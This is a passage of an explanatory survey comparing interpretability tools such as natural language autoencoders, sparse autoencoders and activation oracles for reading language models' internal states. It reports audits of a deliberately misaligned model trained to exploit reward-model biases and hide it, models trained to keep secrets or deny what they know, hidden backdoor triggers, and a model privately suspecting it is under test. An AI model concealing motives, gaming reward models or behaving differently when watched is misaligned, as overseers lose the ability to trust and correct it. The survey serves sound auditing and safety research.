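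z = a₁Vh₁ + a₂Vh₂ + … + aₙVhₙ

where the h's are the earlier activations at layer 24, the a's are the weights, and V is a learned matrix. This improved the scores for historical period and left the others about the same. That makes sense, because signs of a book's age are scattered over its vocabulary and spelling.

Averaging neighbouring activations and describing the average once takes less compute than describing each activation. Bazzani and Mossing trained their multiscale NLA on single positions 75% of the time, and otherwise on averages over 4, 16, 64 or 256 positions. In their pooling tests, mentioned earlier, wider windows made a secret word steadily harder to recover, because it showed up mainly at one token. They also helped to reveal a fabricated record, until they were longer than the fabricated passage.

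A simple calculation gives both results. Suppose a signal of strength s is present at m neighbouring positions, while unrelated content of typical size σ varies independently from each position to the next. Averaging over w positions shrinks the unrelated content to σ/√w. The signal keeps its full strength as long as the window stays inside the m positions, and beyond that it shrinks to s·m/w. The ratio of signal to unrelated content is therefore

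- (s/σ) · √w, if w is at most m
- (s/σ) · m/√w, if w is larger than m

The table gives this ratio relative to a window of one position:

| Window | Signal at 1 position | Signal at 16 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 256 | 0.06 | 1 |

The best window is exactly as wide as the signal. Real gains from averaging will be smaller, because neighbouring activations share much of their content, which averaging doesn't remove. Training on averages also helped. At wide windows, the multiscale NLA recovered both secret words and added concepts better than the multilayer NLA did.

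The best resolution therefore depends on how many tokens the information spans, which a user often doesn't know in advance. Someone looking for a single moment of recognition needs individual tokens, but for an attitude that lasts a paragraph, the paragraph's average is less noisy than a single token. One could also average an SAE feature's strength over a window, but the study didn't test this.

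### Information that may resist words

Free text may leave out some information because the model can't express it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular input, might be unable to name the trigger even though other tools could detect it in the activations. They call this concern speculative and report that it hasn't been an obstacle in their audits.

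*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the concern some substance. The paper's method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation h at a given layer affects the model's final-layer vectors at the same and later positions, and averages this effect over a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix J for each layer. The lens then scores every token in the vocabulary:

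scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here W is the model's matrix for turning a final vector into token scores, "norm" is the model's rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each token therefore has its own direction, and moving an activation in that direction makes the model more likely to say the token now or later. The researchers use "J-space" to mean the set of combinations of a few such directions, usually no more than 25.

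The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. To test whether this small part does anything special, the researchers took vectors that represent whole concepts and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. In each trial, they swapped one concept for another along just one of the two parts, keeping the magnitude of the swap the same. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the outside part.

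A test with line lengths shows that the model can use information that lies outside the J-space. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage with line breaks at a regular width and continued it with breaks in about the right places. It must have kept track of the number of characters, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Changing the forties to sixties in the J-space changed this answer to 65 but had no effect on where the model broke its lines. The model can evidently use the same information in one form for an automatic task and in another for a report. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the J-space isn't involved in most of what the model does, including fluent speech and the recall of simple facts.

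An NLA may be able to describe more than the J-space, because its verbalizer is a separate, trained model that may learn to describe things the original model can't report about itself. NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, far above 10%, but this doesn't show that their explanations describe more than the J-space. If an explanation mentions France, the reconstructor can add everything that usually accompanies France in an activation, including the 93% of the concept's vector that lies outside the J-space. A direct test would run an NLA on the line-break passages and check how often its explanations contained the correct character count when nobody had asked for it.

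An SAE has no such bottleneck, because it can find features in an activation without putting the activation into words. The researchers found that most SAE features lie outside the J-space, and that these are mainly low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping. A list can therefore include a character-count feature if the SAE has learned one and someone has labelled it correctly. But an SAE can miss information that the model doesn't store as a sum of directions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that an NLA might in principle be able to read it. Some of this information could be in the part of the SAE error that no linear map can predict, but none of these studies checked whether NLA explanations describe that part.

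The small size of the J-space is also a reason not to judge importance by variance or strength. A reader who keeps only the strongest features, or an NLA that describes only the largest contributions to an activation, can leave out the part that the model's reasoning depends on.

### Running costs

The largest omission is that most activations are never explained, because explaining them all would take too much compute. The NLA of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million. They consider it impractical to do this for longer transcripts.

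Reading an SAE's features takes one matrix product, which is about 170 million multiplications for the Gemma-2-2B SAE with 73,728 features and 2,304 dimensions. An NLA for the same model would use at least 2 billion multiplications per generated token. Generating 500 tokens would therefore take at least a trillion, about 6,000 times as many as reading the SAE's features. The Jacobian lens also needs little computation, with one matrix product per layer and another to score the vocabulary. Labelling the SAE's features takes extra computation, but only once per dictionary.

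Training an NLA also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

Users of NLAs therefore have to sample tokens. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, they explained 50 random tokens from each transcript. In a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA detected this suspicion less often than the model openly stated it. They attribute this to the sampling, since the model's remarks make up a small part of a response several thousand tokens long. For example, if a signal is present at 10 of 3,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 has about a 15% chance of including at least one of them. However, even the explanations of tokens right next to such remarks didn't mention a test, so denser sampling would not have solved the whole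 problem.

Averaging reduces the number of explanations further. A 10,000-token transcript needs 625 with windows of 16 positions and 40 with windows of 256. But the first signals that averaging loses are those at a single token, such as the secret word. To find them, a user can run an SAE or the Jacobian lens on every token and use the NLA only at the few positions where something unusual appears. This works only if the concept has an SAE feature or a single-word name, because otherwise neither tool will direct the user to the right token.

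## Which kind of explanation answers questions about a model better

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs with SAEs in two ways, and the results seem to conflict. When they checked NLA claims against SAE features, the claims were often more specific than the features. But when an AI agent investigated a model with a hidden motive, it found only narrow habits with the SAE, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and found the general motive behind them with the NLA.

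The results are compatible because the check measured how much a claim rules out, while the investigation was about why the model behaves as it does. A feature for chocolate in recipes is specific, but it doesn't explain the behavior. The motive, exploiting the known biases of reward models, is general because it accounts for dozens of habits, but it isn't vague. Very few texts discuss such biases, so mentioning them probably carries at least as many bits as mentioning chocolate.

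### What agreement with sparse features can confirm

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured whether SAE features supported NLA explanations from several stages of training. They found strong agreement overall but say it is hard to measure precisely, because a broad feature can't confirm a narrow claim.

Suppose an NLA explanation says that a text is about the Joseon dynasty and mentions King Jungjong, and the SAE has an active feature labelled "Korean history and culture". The feature supports the claim about the dynasty fairly well, but it would fit any other Korean king just as well as Jungjong. Specific claims like the one about Jungjong most need checking, because they are so often false. The agreement is therefore good evidence that both tools identify the same subject, but little evidence that the NLA's extra detail is correct.

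### An audit for a hidden motive

The audit is the most direct comparison of the two tools on a practical task. Its target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic researchers had deliberately misaligned in two stages. They first trained it on text that included invented documents about a fake University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, ranging from harmless ones, such as liking chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so.

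To win, the auditing agent had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting errors in reward models, not just list its odd habits.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE for this model at the same layer, using only generic text. They left out the fake documents because, in earlier auditing work by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own data and failed with one trained on data without the documents. The successful SAE may therefore have helped mainly by letting agents search for incriminating text.

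The comparison was not entirely equal, even though both methods used the same generic text. The NLA started as a copy of the target model, so its weights contained whatever the target had learned from the fake paper, whereas the SAE had to learn its features from activations on generic text. The developers acknowledge this and say they would also start from the target in a real audit. Whether the knowledge comes from the activation or the verbalizer's weights hardly matters to an auditor, as long as the audit finds the motive, but it does matter for the claim that NLAs read activations better than SAEs do. A useful control would be to run the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If its explanations still mentioned reward-model bias, the idea would be coming from the verbalizer.

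The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the published version of this test. It could talk to the target, and in different runs it also had the NLA, the SAE, a search tool for the training data, or some combination of these. Each run was one long investigation that ended with a report.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. A report won if it established that the target had knowledge of its biases as a documented phenomenon, for instance by naming the Oxford study. The researchers found that an earlier grader gave too little credit to evidence from model internals, so they added a clause to correct this. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until the grader's results matched theirs, and froze it. The procedure is sensible, but the people who adjusted the rubric also developed one of the tools.

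Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, gives the win rates for agents without training data. The other entries in the table are the paper's findings in words:

| Training data the agent could search | Without the NLA | With the NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3%, even with other interpretability tools | 12–15% |
| Pretraining corpus only | Search alone did well | No benefit |
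| Pretraining corpus and all later training data | Worse than with the pretraining corpus alone | Better than without the NLA |

The SAE did not reliably raise win rates in any setting.

A typical successful agent using the NLA got the target to show one of its habits, ran the NLA over the response, and found explanations that described the habit as a known reward-model bias. Most of these explanations came from the token that opens the assistant's turn. However, at least 85% of the NLA runs without training data failed. If runs are independent, ten of them would give an auditor a 72% to 80% chance of at least one correct report, but the auditor would still have to work out which reports were correct.

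Plain search of the pretraining corpus worked well because the fake documents were in it, and the agent often found them almost immediately by searching for "reward model" or something similar. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the NLA was almost a distraction in this setting. Agents that also had the later training data did worse, apparently because they assumed the misalignment came from that data and searched mostly there. Someone who has the right documents and knows roughly where to look may therefore need neither tool. But Anthropic points out that in practice incriminating data may be extremely rare, or no particular data may be responsible.

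The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agents found. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already seen to the motive behind it. This audit therefore gives little reason to prefer the NLA to a user who wants a complete list of a model's habits.

The result also comes from a single model, which Anthropic calls a toy model of misalignment, with a single motive. The researchers implanted that motive using documents that state it in words, which may favor a tool that produces words. A motive learned gradually from rewards, with no text describing it, would be a harder test for NLAs.

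### Activation oracles against earlier tools

An oracle lets the user ask for the hidden fact directly. Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on models trained to keep secrets and compared the results with those other researchers had obtained using SAEs and several other tools. One of these tools was the logit lens, which multiplies a middle-layer activation by the model's output matrix and lists the words that score highest.

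| Task | What the auditor must find | Best earlier tool that reads activations | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A secret word that the model hints at but never states | Logit lens, 4% | 21% |
| Secret Side Constraint | A base64-encoded instruction that the model follows but doesn't reveal | Logit lens, 52% | 59% |
| User Gender | The user's gender, which the model assumes but denies knowing | SAE | Better than the SAE |

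The best earlier score on Taboo was 4%, so the SAE methods scored at most 4% there. They did best on User Gender, perhaps because gender is a common concept that an SAE is likely to have features for, while a particular secret word may have no feature of its own.

Another test used models trained to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between each model's activations before and after this training. It scored about 2 out of 5, which means it identified the subject of the training, such as risky finance. The baseline, a specialized tool for comparing models, had the same average score but needed about 100 trial runs to set its strength.

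The oracle's main advantage over the earlier tools is convenience, since it needs only one question, while they needed hand-built procedures of up to four steps. But the user has to know what to ask. A user who asks for the secret word has already been told that there is one, whereas the agent in the audit had to work out for itself what the model was hiding.

Methods that don't read activations also did well. The best one had the model write the user's turn, starting from a phrase like "The secret is", and beat or matched the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people and then gave them only a name. When asked about that person's favourite food or sport, the oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained ones. The models scored over 80% when asked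 open questions directly, so an oracle is worth using here only if the model might refuse or lie.

Oracles can also fail on simple questions about what a model is about to do. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, an oracle predicted whether the model would choose A or B from the last tokens before the answer. Its AUC was 0.55, meaning that, given one case of each kind, it ranked them correctly 55% of the time. In the same study, a linear probe trained to detect flattery reached 77%. The two results are not directly comparable because the tasks differ, and the probe's figure is probably too high because it comes from the probe's own training data. Still, when the question is known in advance and labelled examples exist, a probe is an obvious alternative to both oracles and feature lists.

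Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether training a model to describe activations helps it answer questions about them. They turned NLA verbalizers into oracles by training them on question-and-answer data. These did better than oracles trained only on that data. However, oracles first trained to reproduce the tokens before an activation were often about as good, and that training is simpler and takes less compute. More reinforcement learning of the NLA didn't always improve the resulting oracle, which suggests that describing activations and answering questions about them require partly different skills.

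### When the text already has the answer

The auditing tests involve facts that the target's text is meant to conceal. A user could answer most other questions by reading the text, so an explanation is useful only if it adds something. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five of their tests of NLA explanations.

Bazzani and Mossing looked for properties of a text that Qwen3-8B's activations encode but that Qwen can't report well when asked. They used three collections: English essays by writers with one of nine native languages, prose from three historical periods, and blog posts by people in three age groups. They removed texts that stated or directly implied the property. Qwen then guessed the property under 32 different wordings of the question. In one condition it read the text, and in the other it read only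 NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from the text, with eight samples for each.

Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the source text for almost every wording, so the activations seem to carry information that Qwen doesn't use well when it answers a direct question. But the verbalizer is also a version of Qwen with extra training, so some of the gain may come from its own inferences.

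Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, was much more accurate than Qwen when it read the text alone. So whether an explanation helps depends on which model would otherwise read the text. The test did not include an SAE. A list of SAE features for foreign-sounding grammar or old-fashioned spelling might have helped Qwen in the same way.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) compared all three tools with reading the text on another kind of question, whether a particular change to the prompt would change what the model does. They built a pipeline called CHIVE, which finds surprising behavior in ordinary conversations and investigates it by editing the prompt and rerunning the model.

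In one example, a short script defines a function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 responses misstated the range. The parameter names caused the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 responses when the pipeline renamed them "a" and "b".

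Each test question in the study proposes one such edit. The correct answer is "yes" if the edit changed the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if the change was at most 15 points. The "no" cases are hard to guess because the investigating model had selected those edits as promising enough to try.

Opus 4.8 read the transcript and gave the probability that the edit would matter. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to one tool:

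| Tool | What one call returned |
|---|---|
| Activation oracle | An answer to a question about a chosen part of the transcript |
| NLA | Descriptions of the activations at up to 32 positions |
| SAE | The 15 strongest features, with labels, at up to 32 positions |

None of the tools led to better predictions than the transcript alone, for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when the number of positions and calls varied. Having Claude Fable 5 optimize each tool's prompts and settings overnight didn't help either.

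The people who ran this study had little reason to want this result, because Karvonen was first author on the activation oracle paper, and Ong and Kantamneni were lead authors on the NLA paper. That makes the finding more convincing than if a critic of the tools had produced it.

The tools' output sometimes improved the predictions. In the randomNum case, according to the NLA's text, Gemma was probably generating a random integer between "min" and "max", which helped the predictor identify the names as the cause. In other cases, the output misled the predictor or left out what mattered. The outputs almost always mentioned both what the edit would change and the behavior in question, but these were usually visible in the transcript anyway. A judge found that the NLA's text explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

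Finer detail about the model's state would probably not have helped much, because the predictor needed information about how different parts of the text affected the behavior. It also had plenty of detail already, since five SAE calls could return 2,400 labels and the NLA could produce 160 descriptions. But the SAE's output included only the 15 strongest features at each position, so the study doesn't rule out that a weaker feature was informative.

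In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues warn against applying the result too broadly. Most of the behaviors were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story. In real audits, researchers more often want to know what a model believed, such as whether it knew it was covering up misbehavior. The activations may represent such a belief more clearly than they represent the cause of a coding mistake. But Karvonen and colleagues add that failing on simple, checkable behavior is not encouraging for behavior that is harder to check. They also note that most audit case studies don't report what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the tool contributed.

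In both the audit and the CHIVE study, the reader using the tools was more capable than the model being studied. The NLA helped in the audit, where the target was concealing the answer, but not in CHIVE, where Opus could infer much from the prompt and response. An explanation seems most likely to help when the text is uninformative or the reader is too weak to interpret it. Future auditors may often be too weak to interpret the text if they have to examine models more capable than themselves.

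### Mathematics without written steps

A transcript can't show a calculation that the model never writes down. Bazzani and Mossing used MATH problems to test whether NLA text reveals the reasoning behind answers given without written steps, and they compare their test with Hu and Greenblatt's test of the same question.

The MATH test required only a plausible method, which is weak evidence of what the model did. If the verbalizer can infer from the activation only that the problem is about the roots of a polynomial, it can still mention Vieta's formula because it often appears in such problems, even if Qwen guessed the answer.

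Wrong answers make a better test. If the model answers 17 when the answer is 19, an informative explanation would include the mistake that led to 17. The explanation would be stronger evidence if a reader couldn't guess that mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone. So far, the open NLAs give hints of unwritten reasoning but not a reliable record of it. Oracles have a similar problem. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use* reports that when asked what answer the model was about to give to an arithmetic problem, an oracle made up numbers regardless of the problem.

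### Replies in Russian

An unprompted description can point to a cause nobody had thought to ask about. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA over a conversation with a Russian reply, and its explanations repeatedly described the user's real first language as Russian. These descriptions began before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

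They then searched the NLA's explanations of five conversations for the names of languages. The model had switched to a different language in each one, either Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In every case the explanations mentioned the right language well before the model began to use it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. This suggested that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers looked for such examples and found them.

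An oracle could have confirmed this if asked whether the model represented the user as Russian, but nobody had a reason to ask. The NLA's repeated mentions of Russian are also harder to dismiss as a guess than an oracle's "yes" would have been.

Like an NLA's description, a list of SAE features doesn't depend on a question. A feature for Russian would be easy to notice if it were among the strongest at many tokens of an English conversation. The case therefore shows that unprompted descriptions have an advantage over oracles, but not necessarily that NLAs have one over SAEs. The NLA may still have made the cause easier to see, since its text connected Russian with the user's native language, while a feature label might have been only "Russian".

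### Searching, comparing and scanning with features

The audit and the CHIVE study examine one model at a time, mostly at a few positions in a conversation. Many other questions concern thousands of documents, such as which ones contain sarcasm, how this year's training data differs from last year's, or at which tokens a model seems to detect a scam. An SAE has an advantage on these questions because it uses the same dictionary for every activation and returns numbers.

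Searching a collection takes two steps:

1. Run the SAE over every document once, and record where each feature is active and how strongly.
2. To answer a query, choose the features whose labels fit it and list the documents in which they are strongest.

This can find passages that share a meaning without sharing any words, and each new query needs only a lookup. The earlier audits by Bricken and colleagues give some evidence that it works. An SAE trained on the target's data helped agents win, and Anthropic says the successful tools in its previous experiments worked by leading the auditor to the misaligned training data. That was a drawback when the aim was to read a motive from the model itself, but it is useful for searching a large collection.

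NLA text can also serve as an index. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that agents can search, group and summarize explanations because they are plain text. Searching by theme might work quite well, but searching for a particular person would probably return mostly wrong documents, since most names in NLA explanations are false. The wording also varies between samples, so a search for "sarcasm" could miss an explanation that says "mocking tone", unless another language model reads all the explanations.

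Comparing two datasets is even better suited to features. Suppose each has 10,000 documents, and a feature labelled "medical disclaimers" is active in 3% of the first and 1% of the second. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 10,000 + 0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000) = 0.002

The difference of 0.02 is therefore about ten standard errors. A user can run this calculation for every feature at once and sort the results, without guessing beforehand how the datasets differ. If there were no real differences among 100,000 features, only about one would differ by more than 4.4 standard errors by chance, so a difference of ten stands out. With an NLA, the user would first have to group 20,000 explanations into categories and count them, and the choice of categories could hide the difference.

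The labels need checking before anyone relies on such a comparison. If the feature labeled as medical disclaimers responds to any cautious sentence, the datasets differ in cautious language rather than in medical disclaimers. Absorption can also make a concept seem rarer than it is. Reading a sample of the documents behind each large difference would catch many of these errors.

An NLA takes so much compute to run that it can scan every token only in short texts, while SAEs or linear probes might keep up with a model throughout its training. SAEs and probes also output numbers, so the user can set a cut-off and decide how many false alarms to accept. Suppose a model recognizes a scam at 20 of a million tokens, and a feature is strongly active at 18 of them and at 0.01% of the others. The user then has 118 positions to inspect, of which 15% are real. A lower cut-off might catch all 20 but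 also flag 0.1% of the others, leaving 1,020 positions to inspect. An NLA has no comparable setting, although a user can sample several explanations of the same activation and count how many mention the idea.

An NLA can still be used to count across transcripts. Anthropic has used one to estimate how often Claude suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. The explanations showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of the real conversations sampled. An SAE with a good feature for this suspicion could check every token instead of a random sample, but if it has no such feature, the NLA is the better choice.

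None of the comparisons above tested both tools on a search, a dataset comparison or a full scan, so the argument for using SAEs on these tasks is based mostly on how they work. Researchers could easily test it directly by adding 100 documents of an unusual kind to one of two similar collections and checking whether an agent using each tool can identify what was added in the same computing time. Repeating this with kinds of documents that range from common to very rare would also show how rare a kind must be before the SAE's dictionary starts to fail.

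## Whether a detailed description explains a state or only identifies it

From the word "rabbit" in the NLA explanation of the carrot couplet, a reader can learn what information the activation contains, but not whether Claude is using it to plan a rhyme or merely associates rabbits with carrots. Šekrst and Geld argue that NLA training checks only whether a text identifies the right activation, not whether it correctly describes what the activation does.

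### The argument

Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Reconstruction tests whether a text is sufficient to pick out an activation.
2. A text can pick out an activation while misdescribing what the activation does.
3. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the text explains the activation.

A text explains a state, in their sense, if the role it gives the state is the role the state really plays in producing the output. Their example is an explanation with two clauses. The first says that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Suppose the first clause already gives the reconstructor everything it can use. Three versions of the second clause then score the same, though they imply different things about the model:

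| Second clause | Reconstruction | What should happen if someone suppresses the state |
|---|---|---|
| The model is deciding to soften bad news | Same | Bad news comes out blunter |
| (deleted) | Same | No prediction |
| The model is estimating the reader's social class | Same | Answers depend less on the reader's class |

Šekrst and Geld concede that the second clause would usually change the reconstruction a little. But if the change moves the vector closer to the original, the score improves whether or not the clause is true.

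The first premise is close to a definition. Anthropic wrote that it considers an explanation good if the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it, because nobody can directly check what an activation encodes. If anything, the premise is too generous, since Lek and colleagues showed that a text can rule out half the possible states and get no credit for doing so.

The second premise holds partly because an NLA's reconstruction error compares two vectors at a single layer, while what an activation does depends on the layers after it. The reconstructor has no copies of those later layers. If someone retrained them so that the same activation led to a different output, the explanation's score would not change, but its account of the activation's role would become false. The score can reflect the role when the model encodes that role in the activation itself. For example, "about to write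 'rabbit'" and "has just read 'rabbit'" are probably different vectors, so a text that confuses them may reconstruct worse.

The conclusion of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* follows from its argument, but it is weaker than the title. A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the text explains the activation, though many NLA texts may still do so. Reconstruction quality could even be decent evidence that a text is true, if true texts usually scored much better than false ones.

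### False texts that reconstruct well

*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* tests this by changing the summaries that Claude writes for the warm start. For one NLA, Claude wrote normal summaries. For another, it had to identify what a model would be thinking about and then state related nonsense instead. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Both NLAs read activations from Qwen2.5-7B:

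| Measure | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated the difference in reconstruction, leaving FVEs of 0.70 and 0.68. But the normal NLA still made true claims about 11 times as often, a difference that can't be inferred from the FVEs.

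Training removed the fixed sentence about Carthage, and it also removed nearly all mentions of the city when Claude had worked a love of it into every summary. The share of explanations that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% within 100 iterations and 0.6% within 200. False statements about the text were evidently harder to remove.

There are two possible reasons why a mostly false description can still be used to reconstruct an activation. The first is that a few true words may identify the activation while the false claims add nothing. Even when it was supposed to make everything false, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and those matter most for reconstruction. The second is that the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode. In the first case, a reader could still trust the part about the last token, but in the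 second, even wording that the reconstruction depends on could be false.

Dingeto found the second kind of failure in small NLAs trained on artificial texts. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording, which worked as a private code between the two halves of the NLA. When Dingeto substituted an independently trained reconstructor, the share of false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

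All this supports the second premise, but the judges in these studies checked claims about the source text, while Šekrst and Geld are mainly concerned with claims about what a state does. The test in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time has the same limitation. Šekrst and Geld add that false claims mattered more in that test if they were related to the text, as one would expect if the score measures closeness rather than truth.

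The Qwen experiment also used one small model and only 20,000 documents. Nobody has repeated it on a model the size of Opus 4.6, whose NLA explanations contain far more true claims.

### Whose knowledge the text reports

A true explanation can also mislead if its content came from the verbalizer rather than the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information as information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. If a text mentions the United States and the verbalizer gives the dollar as the currency, it may have recovered only the country from the activation and supplied the currency from its own training.

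They tested two methods older than NLAs. One was the question-answering method of Pan and colleagues, and the other was Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a prompt without any training. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, the same model answered from the source text without any activations:

| Average accuracy | Trained on questions | Patchscopes | Text only |
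|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The activations gave no advantage over the text. The researchers then trained another model to recover the source text from activations at all positions, and had Llama answer the questions from the recovered text. This approach performed about as well as the trained method on most tasks, so these questions can't show whether a verbalizer's output contains anything beyond the input.

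Using a different model as the verbalizer might separate the verbalizer's knowledge from that of the model being explained, so the researchers trained Ministral to answer questions from Llama's activations. Accuracy on currencies fell from 79% with a Llama verbalizer to 0%, and on athletes' sports from 84% to 20%. This doesn't settle whose knowledge the Llama verbalizer was using, because Ministral may have failed to learn to read another model's activations. The drop does make it look harder to build a neutral verbalizer from a different model.

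Facts about invented people make a better test. The researchers trained the target model, but not the verbalizer, on such facts. When each person's country matched the one their name suggested, the trained method gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. With fantasy names and fantasy facts, both methods scored 0% on all six attributes. The trained method's 72% accuracy therefore came mostly from guessing countries based on names.

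They also reversed the arrangement and trained only the verbalizer on the fantasy facts. The target had no information about these people, so a faithful verbalizer should have reported nothing about them, but the trained method gave answers matching the facts 12% to 45% of the time. Some of these matches were luck, since each question had at most ten possible answers. Still, the hidden-motive audit lacked a control of this kind.

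Li and colleagues didn't test NLAs or the newer activation oracles. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did poorly on a similar test with invented people, though better than untrained models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that their verbalizer has less opportunity to draw its own inferences because it receives a single activation instead of the whole context. That is plausible, and Li and colleagues recovered the source text less accurately from single activations. But answers based on that recovered text still matched Patchscopes on about half the tasks, so limiting the input to a single activation does little to prevent such inferences.

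### Editing the explanation to change the model

The developers' best reply is that editing an explanation can change what the model does, as when turning the rabbit into a mouse changed the rhyme about half the time. They steer the real activation h with the difference Δ between the reconstructions from the edited and the original text:

h → h + α ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength. At 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation itself.

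At strengths of 0.5 and above, the couplet no longer ended in "rabbit". A more direct test replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction from the mouse version. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5. The Haiku test used an NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the word "rabbit" picks out a real state. On their weaker reading, the edit sends the reconstructor to a different region of activation space, and only the change in the model's output shows what the state does. The explanation supports this reading because it describes "rabbit" both as the word that has just ended a line, which is false, and as a likely ending for the next line. Steering gives a reason to believe the second claim, but a good reconstruction of the activation gave no reason to prefer it to the first. The developers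 add that the vector might simply make "mouse" more likely.

Their other experiment avoids that problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers ran the NLA on the token that ends the formula and changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in five explanations. They then added the average difference vector to the activation at that token. Opus gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and it still always replied with a number. The edit doesn't specify an odd number, so the vector seems to affect something upstream of the answer.

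The developers call this Opus's latent belief. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and Opus responds as it would if the prompt included the statement that even numbers are penalized. The state would then influence the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition toward certain outputs.

The experiment supports only the weaker reading, though an auditor may only need to know that information about the reward changed the answer. A bigger worry is that the random vector is an easy baseline to beat. An edit about a penalty for long answers would be a better comparison, because it would show whether any mention of a penalty has the same effect. The behavior is also brittle. It depends on the size of the reward, and the developers report that the setup doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public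 API.

Šekrst and Geld want to make such tests routine. A researcher would edit a claim about what a state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the researcher marks the claim as unverified. If it does, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks the claim against the model's behavior. This is sensible and takes relatively few resources, but many claims might never reach the steering step, because editing made a clear difference to the reconstruction for only about 2% of the specific claims that Dingeto tested.

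They also propose printing claims that identify a state separately from claims about its role, and using the error rate for checkable claims as a lower bound on the error rate for uncheckable ones. Printing the claims separately would help readers, but the lower bound is harder to justify because the claim about the rabbit was false of the text and still revealed something true about the plan.

### Suspicion of being tested

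Nobody can directly check whether Opus 4.6 believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the NLA's measurements rose or fell as expected when they changed the circumstances. They counted the model as aware in a transcript if at least one of the 50 explanations sampled for that transcript referred to a test.

| Change | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
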